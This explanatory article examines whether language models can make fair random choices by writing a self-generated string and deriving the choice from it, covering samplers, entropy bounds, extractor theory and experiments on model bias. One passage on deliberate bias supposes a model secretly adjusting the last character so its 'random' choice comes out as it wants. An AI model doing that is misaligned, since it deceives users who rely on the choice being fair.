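# Can a language model's self-generated random string replace a sampler when it must make a random choice?

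## How a model can decide from a string it writes itself

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes have to make random choices, such as flipping a coin, drawing a name or picking a move in a game. They tend to do this badly when the prompt asks only for the choice. In one test from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), 200 requests for a coin flip produced heads 85% of the time. To reduce this problem, a model can first write a random-looking string of characters, such as xK9mQ3p2, and then calculate its choice from them. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, published a prompt for this in October 2025 called String Seed of Thought (SSoT). The prompt doesn't supply any random numbers, which raises the question of where the randomness comes from.

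### Decisions that need chance

A random choice can settle a tie, as when two people have equally strong claims to one school place. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Peter Stone's book on lotteries, *The Luck of the Draw*, distinguishes two things that a lottery might do here. It can keep any reason for favouring one claimant out of the decision, and it can give every claimant the same chance. A die that nobody knows is loaded does the first but not the second. Likewise, a language model that leans towards the first name on a list gives the claimants unequal chances, even if no reason for favouring that name enters the decision.

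In other cases the choice must be random so that nobody can predict it. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using public lotteries to pick municipalities for anti-corruption audits. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a municipality has a 1.3% chance of being picked in any single lottery, but a chance of between 8.6% and 26.4% over a mayor's whole term, depending on the state. A mayor therefore cannot count on avoiding an audit, or wait until just before one to clean up the books.

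In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among moves with set probabilities so that an opponent cannot predict the move. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model guards four servers and can inspect one on each request. An attacker watches the model's behaviour, then attacks one server, and succeeds unless the model inspects that server. If the model inspects server *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the attacker's best choice is the server with the smallest probability, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − min *p<sub>i</sub>*. The model does best by inspecting all four with equal probability, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. If it never inspects server D, the attacker can succeed every time by choosing D, even if each inspection seemed sensible on its own.

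More ordinary tasks can also require random choices. A model that writes multiple-choice questions should spread the correct answers across A, B, C and D, and a model that imitates survey respondents should give a minority opinion about as often as real respondents do.

In all of these cases, the instruction sets a target distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the options should come up over many runs. The model outputs only one option per run, and no single answer can be right or wrong, since "tails" is a valid result of a fair coin. Only the frequencies over repeated runs show whether the model followed the instruction. The model also can't correct for its earlier answers, because in the usual deployment each run is independent, so a run that answers "heads" has no record that the last nine did the same.

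### Where a language model's randomness comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the neural network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This step involves no chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the trained network is a fixed function and the same input always yields the same probabilities.

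The random choice happens afterwards in the sampler, which is software outside the network that draws the next token. Suppose the network gives "heads" a probability of 0.8 and "tails" 0.2. The sampler takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator and picks "heads" if the number is below 0.8 and "tails" otherwise. It then appends the token to the text, the network computes new probabilities, and the sampler draws again.

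A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic algorithm that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long run of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same run, so the seed has to come from somewhere unpredictable. Modular's inference software defaults to a cryptographically secure random seed. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also describes a random seed as the default. Users can fix the seed instead, but Google then promises only a best effort at repeating the same response.

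The user's other control is the temperature, which spreads or concentrates the probabilities before the draw. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the network's score for token *i*, then at temperature *T* the sampler uses

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

If the coin is 80/20 at *T* = 1, it becomes roughly 94/6 at *T* = 0.5 and roughly 67/33 at *T* = 2. At *T* = 0 the formula no longer applies, and the software picks the most likely token each time. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, calls this greedy sampling.

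Entropy measures how uncertain the result is. For outcomes with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, it is −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*, measured in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads 85% of the time has about 0.61, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), the paper that introduced SSoT, writes the model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and the sampler's random seed. If the prompt and temperature are fixed, only the seed can differ between runs, so any entropy in the model's answers comes from the sampler.

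This account has a small exception. Fresh runs of one prompt at temperature zero should produce identical text, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when asked about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The cause is rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it processes together. This affects only the last digits, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can change the text by swapping the two best tokens when their scores are nearly the same. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000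 texts were identical.

This noise would be a poor source of randomness for a model's choices. The 1,000 texts were identical for their first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and 8 another, which amounts to about 0.07 bits of randomness. A random-looking string might diverge sooner, since many characters could be almost equally likely at each step. But the variation depends on how busy the server is, nobody sets its probabilities, and good engineering removes it. Changing the software can also have a large effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) altered the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts by swapping only the routine that computes the network's attention step. Such changes make results hard to reproduce across machines, but they don't provide a new random choice on each run.

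### Looking random and being unpredictable

The string xK9mQ3p2 looks random. Whether it *is* random depends on what one means, and the method stands or falls with the distinction.

The philosopher Antony Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, calls a sequence a random product if it is disorderly, however it came about, and calls a process random if it involves genuine chance. The two usually occur together, but a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, and a process without chance can produce a disorderly sequence. Eagle also describes pseudorandom sequences, which have an underlying pattern that no efficient test can detect.

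A random choice requires a string that varies between runs. A model at temperature zero might answer every coin-flip request by writing xK9mQ3p2 and working out the result from it. The string looks random, but it is the same every time, so its entropy is zero and the coin always lands on the same side. A model that writes only the letter A or the letter B, with even odds, gives a perfectly fair coin even though its output doesn't look random.

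In one experiment, Misaki and Akiba had a model write 100 strings in sequence at temperature zero. When the model reasoned for longer, its strings were more complex, meaning that a compression program could shrink them less. The researchers conclude that a model can produce "high-entropy strings" through reasoning alone, without randomness in the sampler. This is true if "high-entropy" describes how disordered the strings are, but the experiment doesn't show that the network contains a source of unpredictability. Each new request included the strings from earlier turns, so the prompt was different every time, and a different prompt can lead to a different string without any chance involved. Anyone who reran the whole sequence would get the same 100 strings, apart from rounding effects.

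The sampler's generator is also only pseudo-random. Outsiders can't predict its output because they don't know the seed, and that unpredictability is enough for breaking ties or guarding servers.

### The String Seed of Thought prompt

Misaki posted the paper on 24 October 2025, and Sakana AI later announced that it would appear at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. *String Seed of Thought*, Sakana AI's short public account of the method, presents it as a small addition to the prompt. The model writes a random string in its output, then manipulates the string to derive its answer.

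The full version is a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. It tells the model to start by writing a "unique and complex" string with no obvious structure. The model must then think the question through, basing every probabilistic decision on the exact contents of that string and using all of it, before giving its answer. The string, the reasoning and the answer each go between their own pair of labels so that a program can extract the answer. The user's message only names the options and their probabilities.

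The prompt doesn't specify how to turn the string into a choice, so the model devises its own calculation, called the derivation rule. Misaki and Akiba sorted the models' written reasoning by type and found that two rules dominated. Sum-mod adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division by a fixed number. A rolling hash does the same but first multiplies each code by a different power of some base, so the order of the characters also matters. One variant of the prompt, for games, asks for moves from an equilibrium mixed strategy, and another, for open-ended writing, asks for one diverse response. Others have since adapted the wording. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a version that requires exactly 16 characters.

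Writing a string first helps because the choice then depends on many draws by the sampler. When a model is asked for the choice directly, the result may depend on a single draw, from probabilities that already heavily favour one word. In a reasoning model, that draw can happen partway through the thinking, so the choice is already settled before the model gives its answer. None of the draws that produce the string is a choice between "heads" and "tails", so a preference for one of those words, or for whichever option comes first in the prompt, has little opportunity to affect the result. The characters will have biases of their own, but the derivation rule combines the uncertainty of all of them into one number. Misaki and Akiba prove that under certain conditions the remaining error shrinks as the string gets longer.

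### One string worked through

Sakana AI uses the string xK9mQ3p2 in its online demonstration. Computers store each character as a number, and in the standard ASCII code the eight characters have these values:

| Character | x | K | 9 | m | Q | 3 | p | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 120 | 75 | 57 | 109 | 81 | 51 | 112 | 50 |
| Running total | 120 | 195 | 252 | 361 | 442 | 493 | 605 | 655 |

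For a fair coin, remainder 0 means heads and remainder 1 means tails. Dividing 655 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is tails. (The total printed in the demonstration does not match these characters, but it is also odd, so it gives the same answer.) If the last character had been a 3 instead of a 2, the sum would have been 656 and the answer heads.

Unequal probabilities need a larger divisor. Suppose the first option should come up 30% of the time and the second 70%. The model divides by 100 and assigns remainders 0 to 29 to the first option and 30 to 99 to the second. Dividing 655 by 100 leaves 55, so the model answers with the second option. For rock, paper and scissors, numbered 0 to 2 in that order, it would divide 655 by 3, get a remainder of 1 and play paper.

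The assignment of remainders to options must be fixed before the model computes the sum. Otherwise the model could choose the assignment to produce a particular outcome, regardless of the string.

### What the prompt draws out

SSoT is a form of elicitation, which means using a prompt to bring out an ability that a system already has but does not use under a plainer request. It does not change the network or give the model tools. A capable model can already do each step in the example above, from writing odd-looking characters to adding and dividing. Gu and colleagues found that strong models convert a random seed they are given into a target distribution quite well, but fail when asked to sample from that distribution directly. The difficulty is in producing the random number, and a direct request gives the model no procedure for that.

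Misaki and Akiba compared SSoT with a prompt that also told the model to reason carefully before answering, and left out only the string. With the string, the frequencies came much closer to the target in nearly all their comparisons, so the improvement doesn't come simply from the model thinking for longer.

The method still depends on the sampler for randomness, because a prompt cannot create entropy. Sakana AI writes that the method needs no external random number generator, which is right in the sense that users don't have to supply one. But the sampler still runs a generator, which is external to the network. The model uses its self-generated string to turn that generator's randomness into the right probabilities. This is convenient when users can't control the sampler. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service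 that passes requests on to many companies' models. Users can still ask Sonnet 5 to write a string and choose from it.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* describes a related technique, seed-conditioning, that adds noise at the network's input, so the model doesn't have to write any. With SSoT, the model must write the random string itself and then calculate a choice from it. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, may be unable to do this calculation correctly.

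## What mathematics says a self-generated string can supply

Computer scientists were studying how to use weak sources of randomness decades before language models existed. Radioactive noise and keystroke timing, for instance, are partly unpredictable but don't produce a series of fair coin flips. A randomness extractor is a calculation that turns such a source into almost perfectly random results, and Shaltiel's *An introduction to randomness extractors* surveys the main kinds. The derivation rule is the extractor for a self-generated string, which is also a weak source because some characters are likelier than others and each one depends on those before it.

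### The string sets a ceiling

A derivation rule always turns the same string into the same choice, though different strings can also lead to that choice. Suppose a model must choose evenly among nine options, and one string turns up in 36% of its runs, as one password did when testers repeatedly asked a model for a password. That string's option will then come up at least 36% of the time instead of 11%. A different derivation rule could move the excess to another option but not remove it.

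Min-entropy measures this limit. If the most likely string has probability *p*<sub>max</sub>, the min-entropy is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>max</sub> bits. In the example it is 1.47 bits, while an even choice among nine options needs log<sub>2</sub> 9, or 3.17 bits. The min-entropy of the choice cannot exceed that of the string, and the same holds for ordinary entropy.

Ordinary entropy can be high despite this problem because it is an average. Suppose the other 64% of runs fall evenly on 2<sup>50</sup> different strings. The entropy is then about 33 bits, ten times what a nine-way choice needs, but the repeated string still appears 36% of the time. Shaltiel prefers min-entropy because an extractor gets only one sample from its source, so the worst case matters more than the average.

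The total variation distance measures how far the distribution of the resulting choice is from the target distribution. For actual probabilities *P<sub>i</sub>* and target probabilities *Q<sub>i</sub>*, it is ½ Σ |*P<sub>i</sub>* − *Q<sub>i</sub>*|. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event, so in the nine-way example it is at least 0.36 − 0.11 = 0.25. For the model that guards four servers, a distance of 0.05 from the ideal distribution would raise the attacker's best success rate from 75% to at most 80%.

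A fair coin is still possible when the model produces the same string 36% of the time, because a rule could assign that string to heads along with enough others to make up the missing 14%. But sum-mod assigns strings without regard to how common they are. If the remaining strings split evenly between heads and tails, the coin lands on the repeated string's side 68% of the time.

High min-entropy doesn't guarantee a fair choice either. Eight characters from an alphabet of 64 can hold 48 bits. If the alphabet has as many even codes as odd ones, a source that picks evenly among the strings whose codes add up to an even number has 47 bits of min-entropy, but sum-mod gives heads every time. Chattopadhyay (2022), in *Recent Advances in Randomness Extraction*, shows that every rule for producing one bit has a weakness like this. At least half of all strings must lead to the same result, so a source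 that picks evenly among those strings loses at most one bit of min-entropy and makes the result certain. Whether a rule works therefore depends on how its arithmetic interacts with the irregularities of the string.

### Why adding up the characters helps

Sum-mod works well when the characters are independent, because their biases partly cancel. Suppose a coin flip depends on whether the sum of the character codes is even or odd, and each code is even 60% of the time. With two characters, the sum is even if both codes are even or both are odd, which has probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With three characters, the probability of an even sum is 0.504. Each extra character cuts the gap between the probabilities of even and odd to a fifth, so after *n* characters the total variation distance from a fair coin is 0.5 × 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about one in a million at eight characters.

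Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this as Theorem 4.2. Let *M* be the number of options, and let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the total variation distance between the remainder of the *i*-th character and an even spread over all *M* remainders. If the characters are independent and *M* is prime, the distance between the choice and an even one is at most

½ √(*M* − 1) × (2*d*<sub>1</sub>) × (2*d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (2*d<sub>n</sub>*).

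For the 60/40 coin, *d<sub>i</sub>* is 0.1, so every factor is 0.2. If one character's code is equally likely to be even or odd and is independent of the rest, its factor is zero and the choice is fair no matter how biased the others are. Strong biases take more characters to cancel. With codes that are even 95% of the time, the factor is 0.9, and the distance is still 0.22 after eight characters and takes 38 to fall below 0.01.

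Choices with set percentages usually involve dividing by 100, which isn't prime. Misaki and Akiba handle this in an appendix by adding a term for each divisor. The divisors matter because an even total always leaves an even remainder after division by 100, so a bias towards even totals would carry over to the remainders. Suppose a model draws each character independently and evenly from the 62 letters and digits. The character codes cover 62 of the 100 possible remainders, which makes *d<sub>i</sub>* 0.38 and each factor 0.76. The bound is then 0.55 at eight characters, which is nearly useless, and falls below 0.05 at 17.

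The actual error is much smaller. The same appendix gives a sharper bound using Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the remainders cluster on the cycle from 0 to 99. For this alphabet the largest coefficient is 0.28, and the sharper bound puts the error below 0.0002 at eight characters. A short string can therefore work well even when the simple bound is weak.

Once the 100 remainders are nearly equally likely, assigning 30 of them to one option and 70 to another cannot increase the error. Rounding adds a small error when the target probabilities aren't whole percentages. For example, three equal options would get 33, 33 and 34 remainders, which gives a total variation distance of 0.007 from the target.

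A rolling hash can lose these benefits if the model chooses a bad base, the number whose powers multiply the character codes. If the base is even and the model divides by 2, every term except one is even, so a single character decides the coin flip. With a base of 10 and a divisor of 100, only two characters affect the result. An odd base such as 31 avoids the problem for a coin flip, and 31 also works with a divisor of 100 because the two numbers have no common factor greater than 1.

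All of this depends on the characters being independent. Suppose a model writes characters in pairs whose codes are either both even or both odd. Each code can still be equally likely to be even or odd, but every pair adds up to an even number, so the coin always lands heads, however many pairs the model writes.

To see how closely real strings fit the assumption, Misaki and Akiba examined 5,000 strings from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, averaging about 45 characters. They compared the remainders of neighbouring characters with what independence would predict. The total variation distance was 0.016 for division by 2, 0.028 for division by 3 and 0.065 for division by 9. These small distances are encouraging, but the test covers only pairs of characters, and a string can pass it and still violate the assumption. For example, suppose every character but the last is a fair coin flip, and the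 last always makes the total even. In a string of three or more characters, any two will look independent, even though the others together determine the last one.

Both of the paper's theorems also include a term for the limited number of runs, since even a perfect method rarely gives exactly 50 heads in 100 flips. With 95% confidence, this term puts 100 fair flips within 0.14 of the target. For nine equal options, the margin is 0.21 with 100 runs and 0.02 with 10,000. A small test can therefore miss a moderate bias or suggest one that isn't there.

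### When the characters depend on one another

A language model chooses each token using all the text so far, so its characters are never strictly independent. Misaki and Akiba's Theorem 4.1 allows each character to depend on all the earlier ones. It requires only that every character in the alphabet always has a probability of at least δ of coming next, where δ is a fixed minimum. In an alphabet of *A* characters, no character can therefore have a probability above 1 − (*A* − 1)δ.

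The theorem uses a hash function as its derivation rule instead of sum-mod. The function maps each string to one of a small number *M* of outcomes, and someone must draw it at random from a 2-universal family. In such a family, any two different strings have at most a 1-in-*M* chance of getting the same outcome when the function is drawn. For example, the function can treat the string as a large whole number, multiply it by a random number, add another random number, take the remainder after division by a large prime, and then take the remainder of that result after division by *M*.

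The guarantee comes from the leftover hash lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby published in 1989. Suppose two independent runs use the same hash function, and let *c* be the probability that they produce the same string. Their outcomes match if the strings match or if the function maps two different strings to the same outcome. On average over the family of hash functions, the outcomes therefore match with probability at most *c* + 1/*M*. An even choice among *M* options matches with probability exactly 1/*M*, and any uneven choice matches more often, so if *c* is tiny, the outcomes must be close to even. By the lemma, their average total variation distance from an even choice is at most ½ √(*Mc*).

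It remains to show that *c* is small. Under the condition on δ, each character multiplies *c* by at most

(1 − (*A* − 1)δ)<sup>2</sup> + (*A* − 1)δ<sup>2</sup>.

For an alphabet of 64 characters, a minimum probability of 0.001 and nine options, the multiplier is 0.878. The lemma covers only the average hash function, so an unlucky draw could do worse. Accepting a 10% risk of a bad draw makes the bound ten times the average, or 15 × 0.878<sup>*n*/2</sup>. At eight characters the bound is about 9, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. It is 0.80 at 45 characters and doesn't fall below 0.05 until 88.

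The proof needs 88 characters to guarantee a good result because its condition on the source is weak, though shorter strings may do just as well. The condition allows one character to have a 93.7% chance of coming next at every step, and such a source may supply only 0.19 bits per character, compared with 6 bits for an even draw from 64 characters. The calculation also assumes perfect arithmetic, whereas DeepSeek-R1 did best on a nine-way choice with about 24 characters and made more errors with longer strings.

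### Where the proof and the prompt part ways

Many samplers violate the condition on δ. Top-k truncation keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*. Either can give some characters a probability of zero. Then δ is zero, the multiplier is 1, and the bound in the nine-way example stays at 15 no matter how long the string is.

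The strings may still be good when δ is zero. For example, a sampler that picks evenly among 32 of the 64 characters supplies five bits per character. An upper limit on the probability of the most likely character would be more useful here than a lower limit on that of the least likely. If no character ever has more than a 50% chance of coming next, each adds at least one bit of min-entropy. By the leftover hash lemma, 17 characters are then enough to bring the nine-way bound below 0.05, with the same 10% risk of a bad draw.

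Misaki and Akiba also checked the condition on δ against their 5,000 strings, which used 167 different characters. They estimated how often each character followed each other character. In the worst cases, the rarest follower had a probability near 0.0006, about a tenth of what it would be if all characters were equally likely. They concluded that the strings didn't seriously violate the condition. That is hard to establish from their data, because the average character appears about 1,300 times, and a follower with that probability would turn up less than once on average. The theorem also requires the condition to hold after every possible beginning of a string, but they took only the previous character into account.

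A bigger gap between the theorem and SSoT is how the hash function is chosen. The theorem assumes it is drawn at random, independently of the string, but in SSoT the model picks its own rule after writing the string. If the model always picks sum-mod, it is using one fixed function, which the theorem doesn't cover. If it picks different rules for different strings, the choice of rule could itself favour an option.

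Users could get closer to the theorem by drawing a hash function themselves. They could draw it once and reuse it for every run. But if they put it in the prompt, the model would see it before writing the string, and the string might then depend on it. Revealing the function after the model has written the string, or applying it outside the model, would be safer.

### Removing an unknown bias exactly

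In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann found a way to get perfectly fair results from an unfair coin without knowing how unfair it is. The version in NIST's *unbiased coin flipping algorithm* flips the coin twice and records 1 for heads then tails, or 0 for tails then heads. If the two flips match, it discards them and tries again. When the coin lands heads with probability *p*, each of the two recorded orders has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so they are equally likely whatever *p* is.

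The pairing method needs extra flips. A coin that lands heads 85% of the time, like the model in the coin-flip test, gives two different results in only 25.5% of pairs, so one fair result takes about eight flips on average. With exactly eight flips, there is a 31% chance that the two flips match in all four pairs and the method gives no result. Sum-mod always gives a result, but it is slightly biased. With eight flips of the same coin, its distance from a fair coin is about 0.03.

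The trick suits separate requests better than the characters of one string. If a user sends the same coin-flip prompt many times, with the same settings and fresh random seeds, each run has the same bias and doesn't affect the others. The user could pair up the answers and get a fair coin without asking for a string. Within a single string, the probabilities change from one character to the next, and the trick can fail badly. For example, if the sequence always alternates, starting with heads, the trick gives 1 every time.

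### No fixed rule works for every weak source

In 1986 Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied a source whose bias can change from step to step. *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (Beigi, Etesami and Gohari, 2014) describes it as an adversary with two coins. One coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Before each toss, the adversary looks at the results so far and chooses a coin, but either choice leaves the result uncertain.

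Suppose the derivation rule counts the heads and answers 0 if the number is even. The adversary can use either coin until the last toss, then pick the one more likely to make the number of heads even. The answer will then be 0 with probability 2/3, however many tosses there are. If the adversary used the 2/3 coin every time, the probability of 0 after eight tosses would be within 0.0001 of 1/2.

Santha and Vazirani proved that every other fixed rule has the same problem. Windows on Theory's *Correlations and Bias in Deterministic Extraction* (2012) says that one may as well use the first bit and ignore the rest. Any rule that turns a sequence of tosses into 0 or 1 gives one of those answers for at least half of the sequences. If the adversary makes each of those sequences twice as likely as each of the others, that answer will come up at least 2/3 of the time. The adversary can do this with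 the two coins because, at any point, equally many sequences continue with heads as with tails, and no sequence is more than twice as likely as another, so the chance of heads on the next toss is always between 1/3 and 2/3.

Larger alphabets sometimes make extraction possible. Beigi and colleagues replace the coins with dice and assume that every face of every die has some chance of coming up. If the adversary has five different six-sided dice, a fixed rule can always extract a nearly fair bit. With six dice, this is generally impossible. The result depends on whether the adversary can shift the probabilities of the faces in every possible direction by mixing the dice. Five dice always leave at least one direction out of reach, and a rule can use that direction to extract the bit.

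By contrast, Theorem 4.1 allows any probabilities for the next character as long as none falls below δ, so they can shift in every direction. No fixed derivation rule therefore works for all the strings the theorem covers, and the hash function must be drawn at random. Misaki and Akiba write that a deterministic hash function can produce a nearly even choice despite correlations between characters. For any one source, this is true of most functions in the family, but no single function works for every source.

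### Accidental and deliberate bias

How much this matters depends on where the bias comes from. A model may favour the digit 7 or avoid repeating a letter because of the text it learned from, and such habits have no particular connection with whether the character codes add up to an even number. The impossibility result shows that a bad combination of source and rule exists, but an accidental bias would cause serious trouble only if it closely matched the rule. If the strings vary enough between runs and the rule uses all the characters, sum-mod should remove most of the bias, and somewhat longer strings should remove more.

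The situation changes if something selects the string for its result. A model that knows the derivation rule and can keep a running total is in the same position as the adversary with two coins. It could write a random-looking string and adjust only the last character. Even a slight tendency would bias the coin. If the last character makes the total even 60% of the time, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, regardless of the string's length. Someone who can add text to the prompt might also bias it by asking for strings with a certain property.

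Two strings from separate requests give more protection than one long string. Chattopadhyay describes extractors that combine two independent weak sources. An early one, by Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich, works when each source has min-entropy of more than half its length in bits. A fixed rule can work here because neither source depends on the other's output. Two strings from the same response don't qualify, because the second can depend on the first. Strings from two separate runs are independent if the runs' random seeds are, but each string must still have enough min-entropy, and a model that writes the same string every time provides none.

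The other remedy is a seeded extractor, which combines the weak string with a short, truly random seed. The seed selects the derivation rule, as in Theorem 4.1, and must be independent of the string. Seeded extractors are valuable in computing because a few random bits can yield many more, but they are less useful for a model making a single choice. To flip a coin this way, the user would need at least one truly random bit from outside, and that bit could decide the flip by itself.

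## Experiments that ask for a random choice directly

The simplest way to get a random choice from a model is to ask for one and use the answer. A self-generated string is worth the extra text only if it gives better results than asking directly.

### One prompt, many fresh conversations

Researchers send the same prompt many times, each in a new conversation, and compare the answers with the target distribution. Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 1,024 answers per prompt from models in the Gemini, Qwen and OLMo families. Some prompts asked for a value from a set, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a list of colours, with every value equally likely. Others asked for a number from a continuous range, such as 0 to 1, or from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

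The models did badly on all three tasks. They picked numbers such as 7 and 42 too often, along with values near the middle of the range. When sampling from the bell curve, which peaks at the average, Qwen3-14B most often picked numbers about half a standard deviation above or below it.

The researchers calculated p-values to check whether chance could explain these results. A p-value is the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much as the model did, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a real difference. Across four models and three distributions, the largest p-value was about 2 × 10<sup>−42</sup>. Larger and newer models also missed the target. On the digits, Gemini 3.0 Pro's p-value was below 10<sup>−300</sup>.

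This rules out luck, but a p-value doesn't measure how large a bias is. Over 1,024 flips, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time would typically give a p-value of about 0.001, even though its total variation distance from a fair coin is only 0.05.

The bias is often very large. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. Its distance from an even choice was therefore at least 0.77 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of runs.

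GPT-4o did no better with unequal probabilities. When the prompt asked for option A 70% of the time and option B 30%, it answered A in all 200 runs. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model evidently used the percentages only to find the more likely option. It could also describe the distribution correctly when asked to do that instead of choosing.

Rewording the request made little difference. Over five tasks, answers to the plain request averaged a distance of 0.52 from the target. Seven other versions, including one that named the model's bias and one that gave it a sampling algorithm, averaged between 0.43 and 0.52. A sampling algorithm needs a random number to start from, and the model has to make that up too. Gu and colleagues print an answer in which Qwen3-14B, asked for a random letter, starts from 1234, squares it, takes four digits from the middle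 and converts them to the letter m.

### Why the sampler's settings don't fix the bias

Gu and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by changing the sampler's settings one at a time. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and tried a wide range of top-p and top-k cut-offs, but the p-values for even choices stayed close to zero. Higher temperatures brought the frequencies somewhat closer to the target, but even a temperature of 10 wasn't enough, and at such high temperatures the models often failed to give a number in the requested format.

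Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, got similar results with GPT-4o and Gemma 3. They tested each model on 15 distributions at six combinations of temperature and top-p, with a new conversation for every answer. Only one of the 180 tests had a p-value above 0.01, which they counted as a pass.

Temperature does so little because the gap between the network's scores is so large. If the best option's score is *g* higher than the next one's, the sampler is exp(*g*/*T*) times as likely to pick the best option at temperature *T*. For GPT-4o, the gap was more than 14 on some tasks. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest its provider allows, a gap of 14 makes the best option about 1,100 times as likely as the next one. A 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, which would also scramble the rest of the answer. No finite temperature would give a fair coin,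 because raising the temperature shrinks the gap between two unequal scores but never closes it.

Top-p and top-k may contribute to the bias by removing options, but most of the bias that Ansari (2026) measured in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* was already in the network's probabilities. Ansari calculated the probability that a model would answer with each whole number from 1 to 30, without drawing any samples. A top-p setting of 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance from an even choice.

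### How post-training concentrates the answers

Developers first train a network to continue text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, hold conversations and, in some cases, reason at length.

Gu and colleagues compared models before and after post-training by asking for a digit from 0 to 9 and reading the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. They turned reasoning off so that the models couldn't choose a digit before answering. After post-training, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%, while OLMo 3 7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The matching base models gave no digit more than 14%.

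Ansari made the same kind of comparison for 15 pairs of models, and post-training made the answers less even in every pair. The table gives the total variation distance from an even choice for some models from both studies. The distances for Gu and colleagues are calculated from their published percentages.

| Model | Choice | Study | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 to 9 | Gu and colleagues | 0.122 | 0.774 |
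| OLMo 3 7B | 0 to 9 | Gu and colleagues | 0.111 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 to 30 | Ansari | 0.135 | 0.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 30 | Ansari | 0.107 | 0.623 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1 to 30 | Ansari | 0.145 | 0.260 |

Models differ in which number they choose most often, and a model's base version doesn't predict its choice after post-training. Gemma 3 4B's base version did not favour 17, but the post-trained version chose 17 almost every time. Qwen3-1.7B's base version gave 17 the highest probability, but post-training moved 99% of the probability to 15. Across models, post-trained versions almost never chose the first or last number in the range, and they avoided multiples of 10. People also favour certain numbers, but less strongly. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9 chose 7.

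These comparisons suggest that post-training causes much of the bias, and two results in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* support this. In OLMo 2, the average distance from the target rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. In Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the version trained on instructions, but 0.17 for a version trained on trillions of additional tokens and not on instructions, so additional training alone doesn't explain the increase.

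This evidence doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, because each stage of OLMo 2 builds on the one before. The prompts also differ somewhat. Ansari, for example, gave the base models two worked examples to continue and the post-trained models an instruction.

It also doesn't prove that base models can follow a target distribution. They may have no strong preference, which gives the right result when every option should be equally likely. One task in the same study asked for five options with probabilities of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. A model that ignored these probabilities and chose evenly would be 0.30 away from the target. The three base models were between 0.30 and 0.36 away, so they did no better than choosing evenly.

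### When the model can see its earlier answers

A model has no access to its earlier answers when each comes from a separate run. Researchers have tried two ways of providing them. In sequential sampling, each new request includes previous answers. In batched sampling, the model writes many values in a single response.

Both can make the frequencies look much better. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all of its earlier digits, it chose the ten digits about equally often. However, it tended to avoid digits it had used recently, so an observer could tell which digits were unlikely to come next. When it saw only its last digit, it did much worse and tended to alternate between low digits (1 and 2) and 7.

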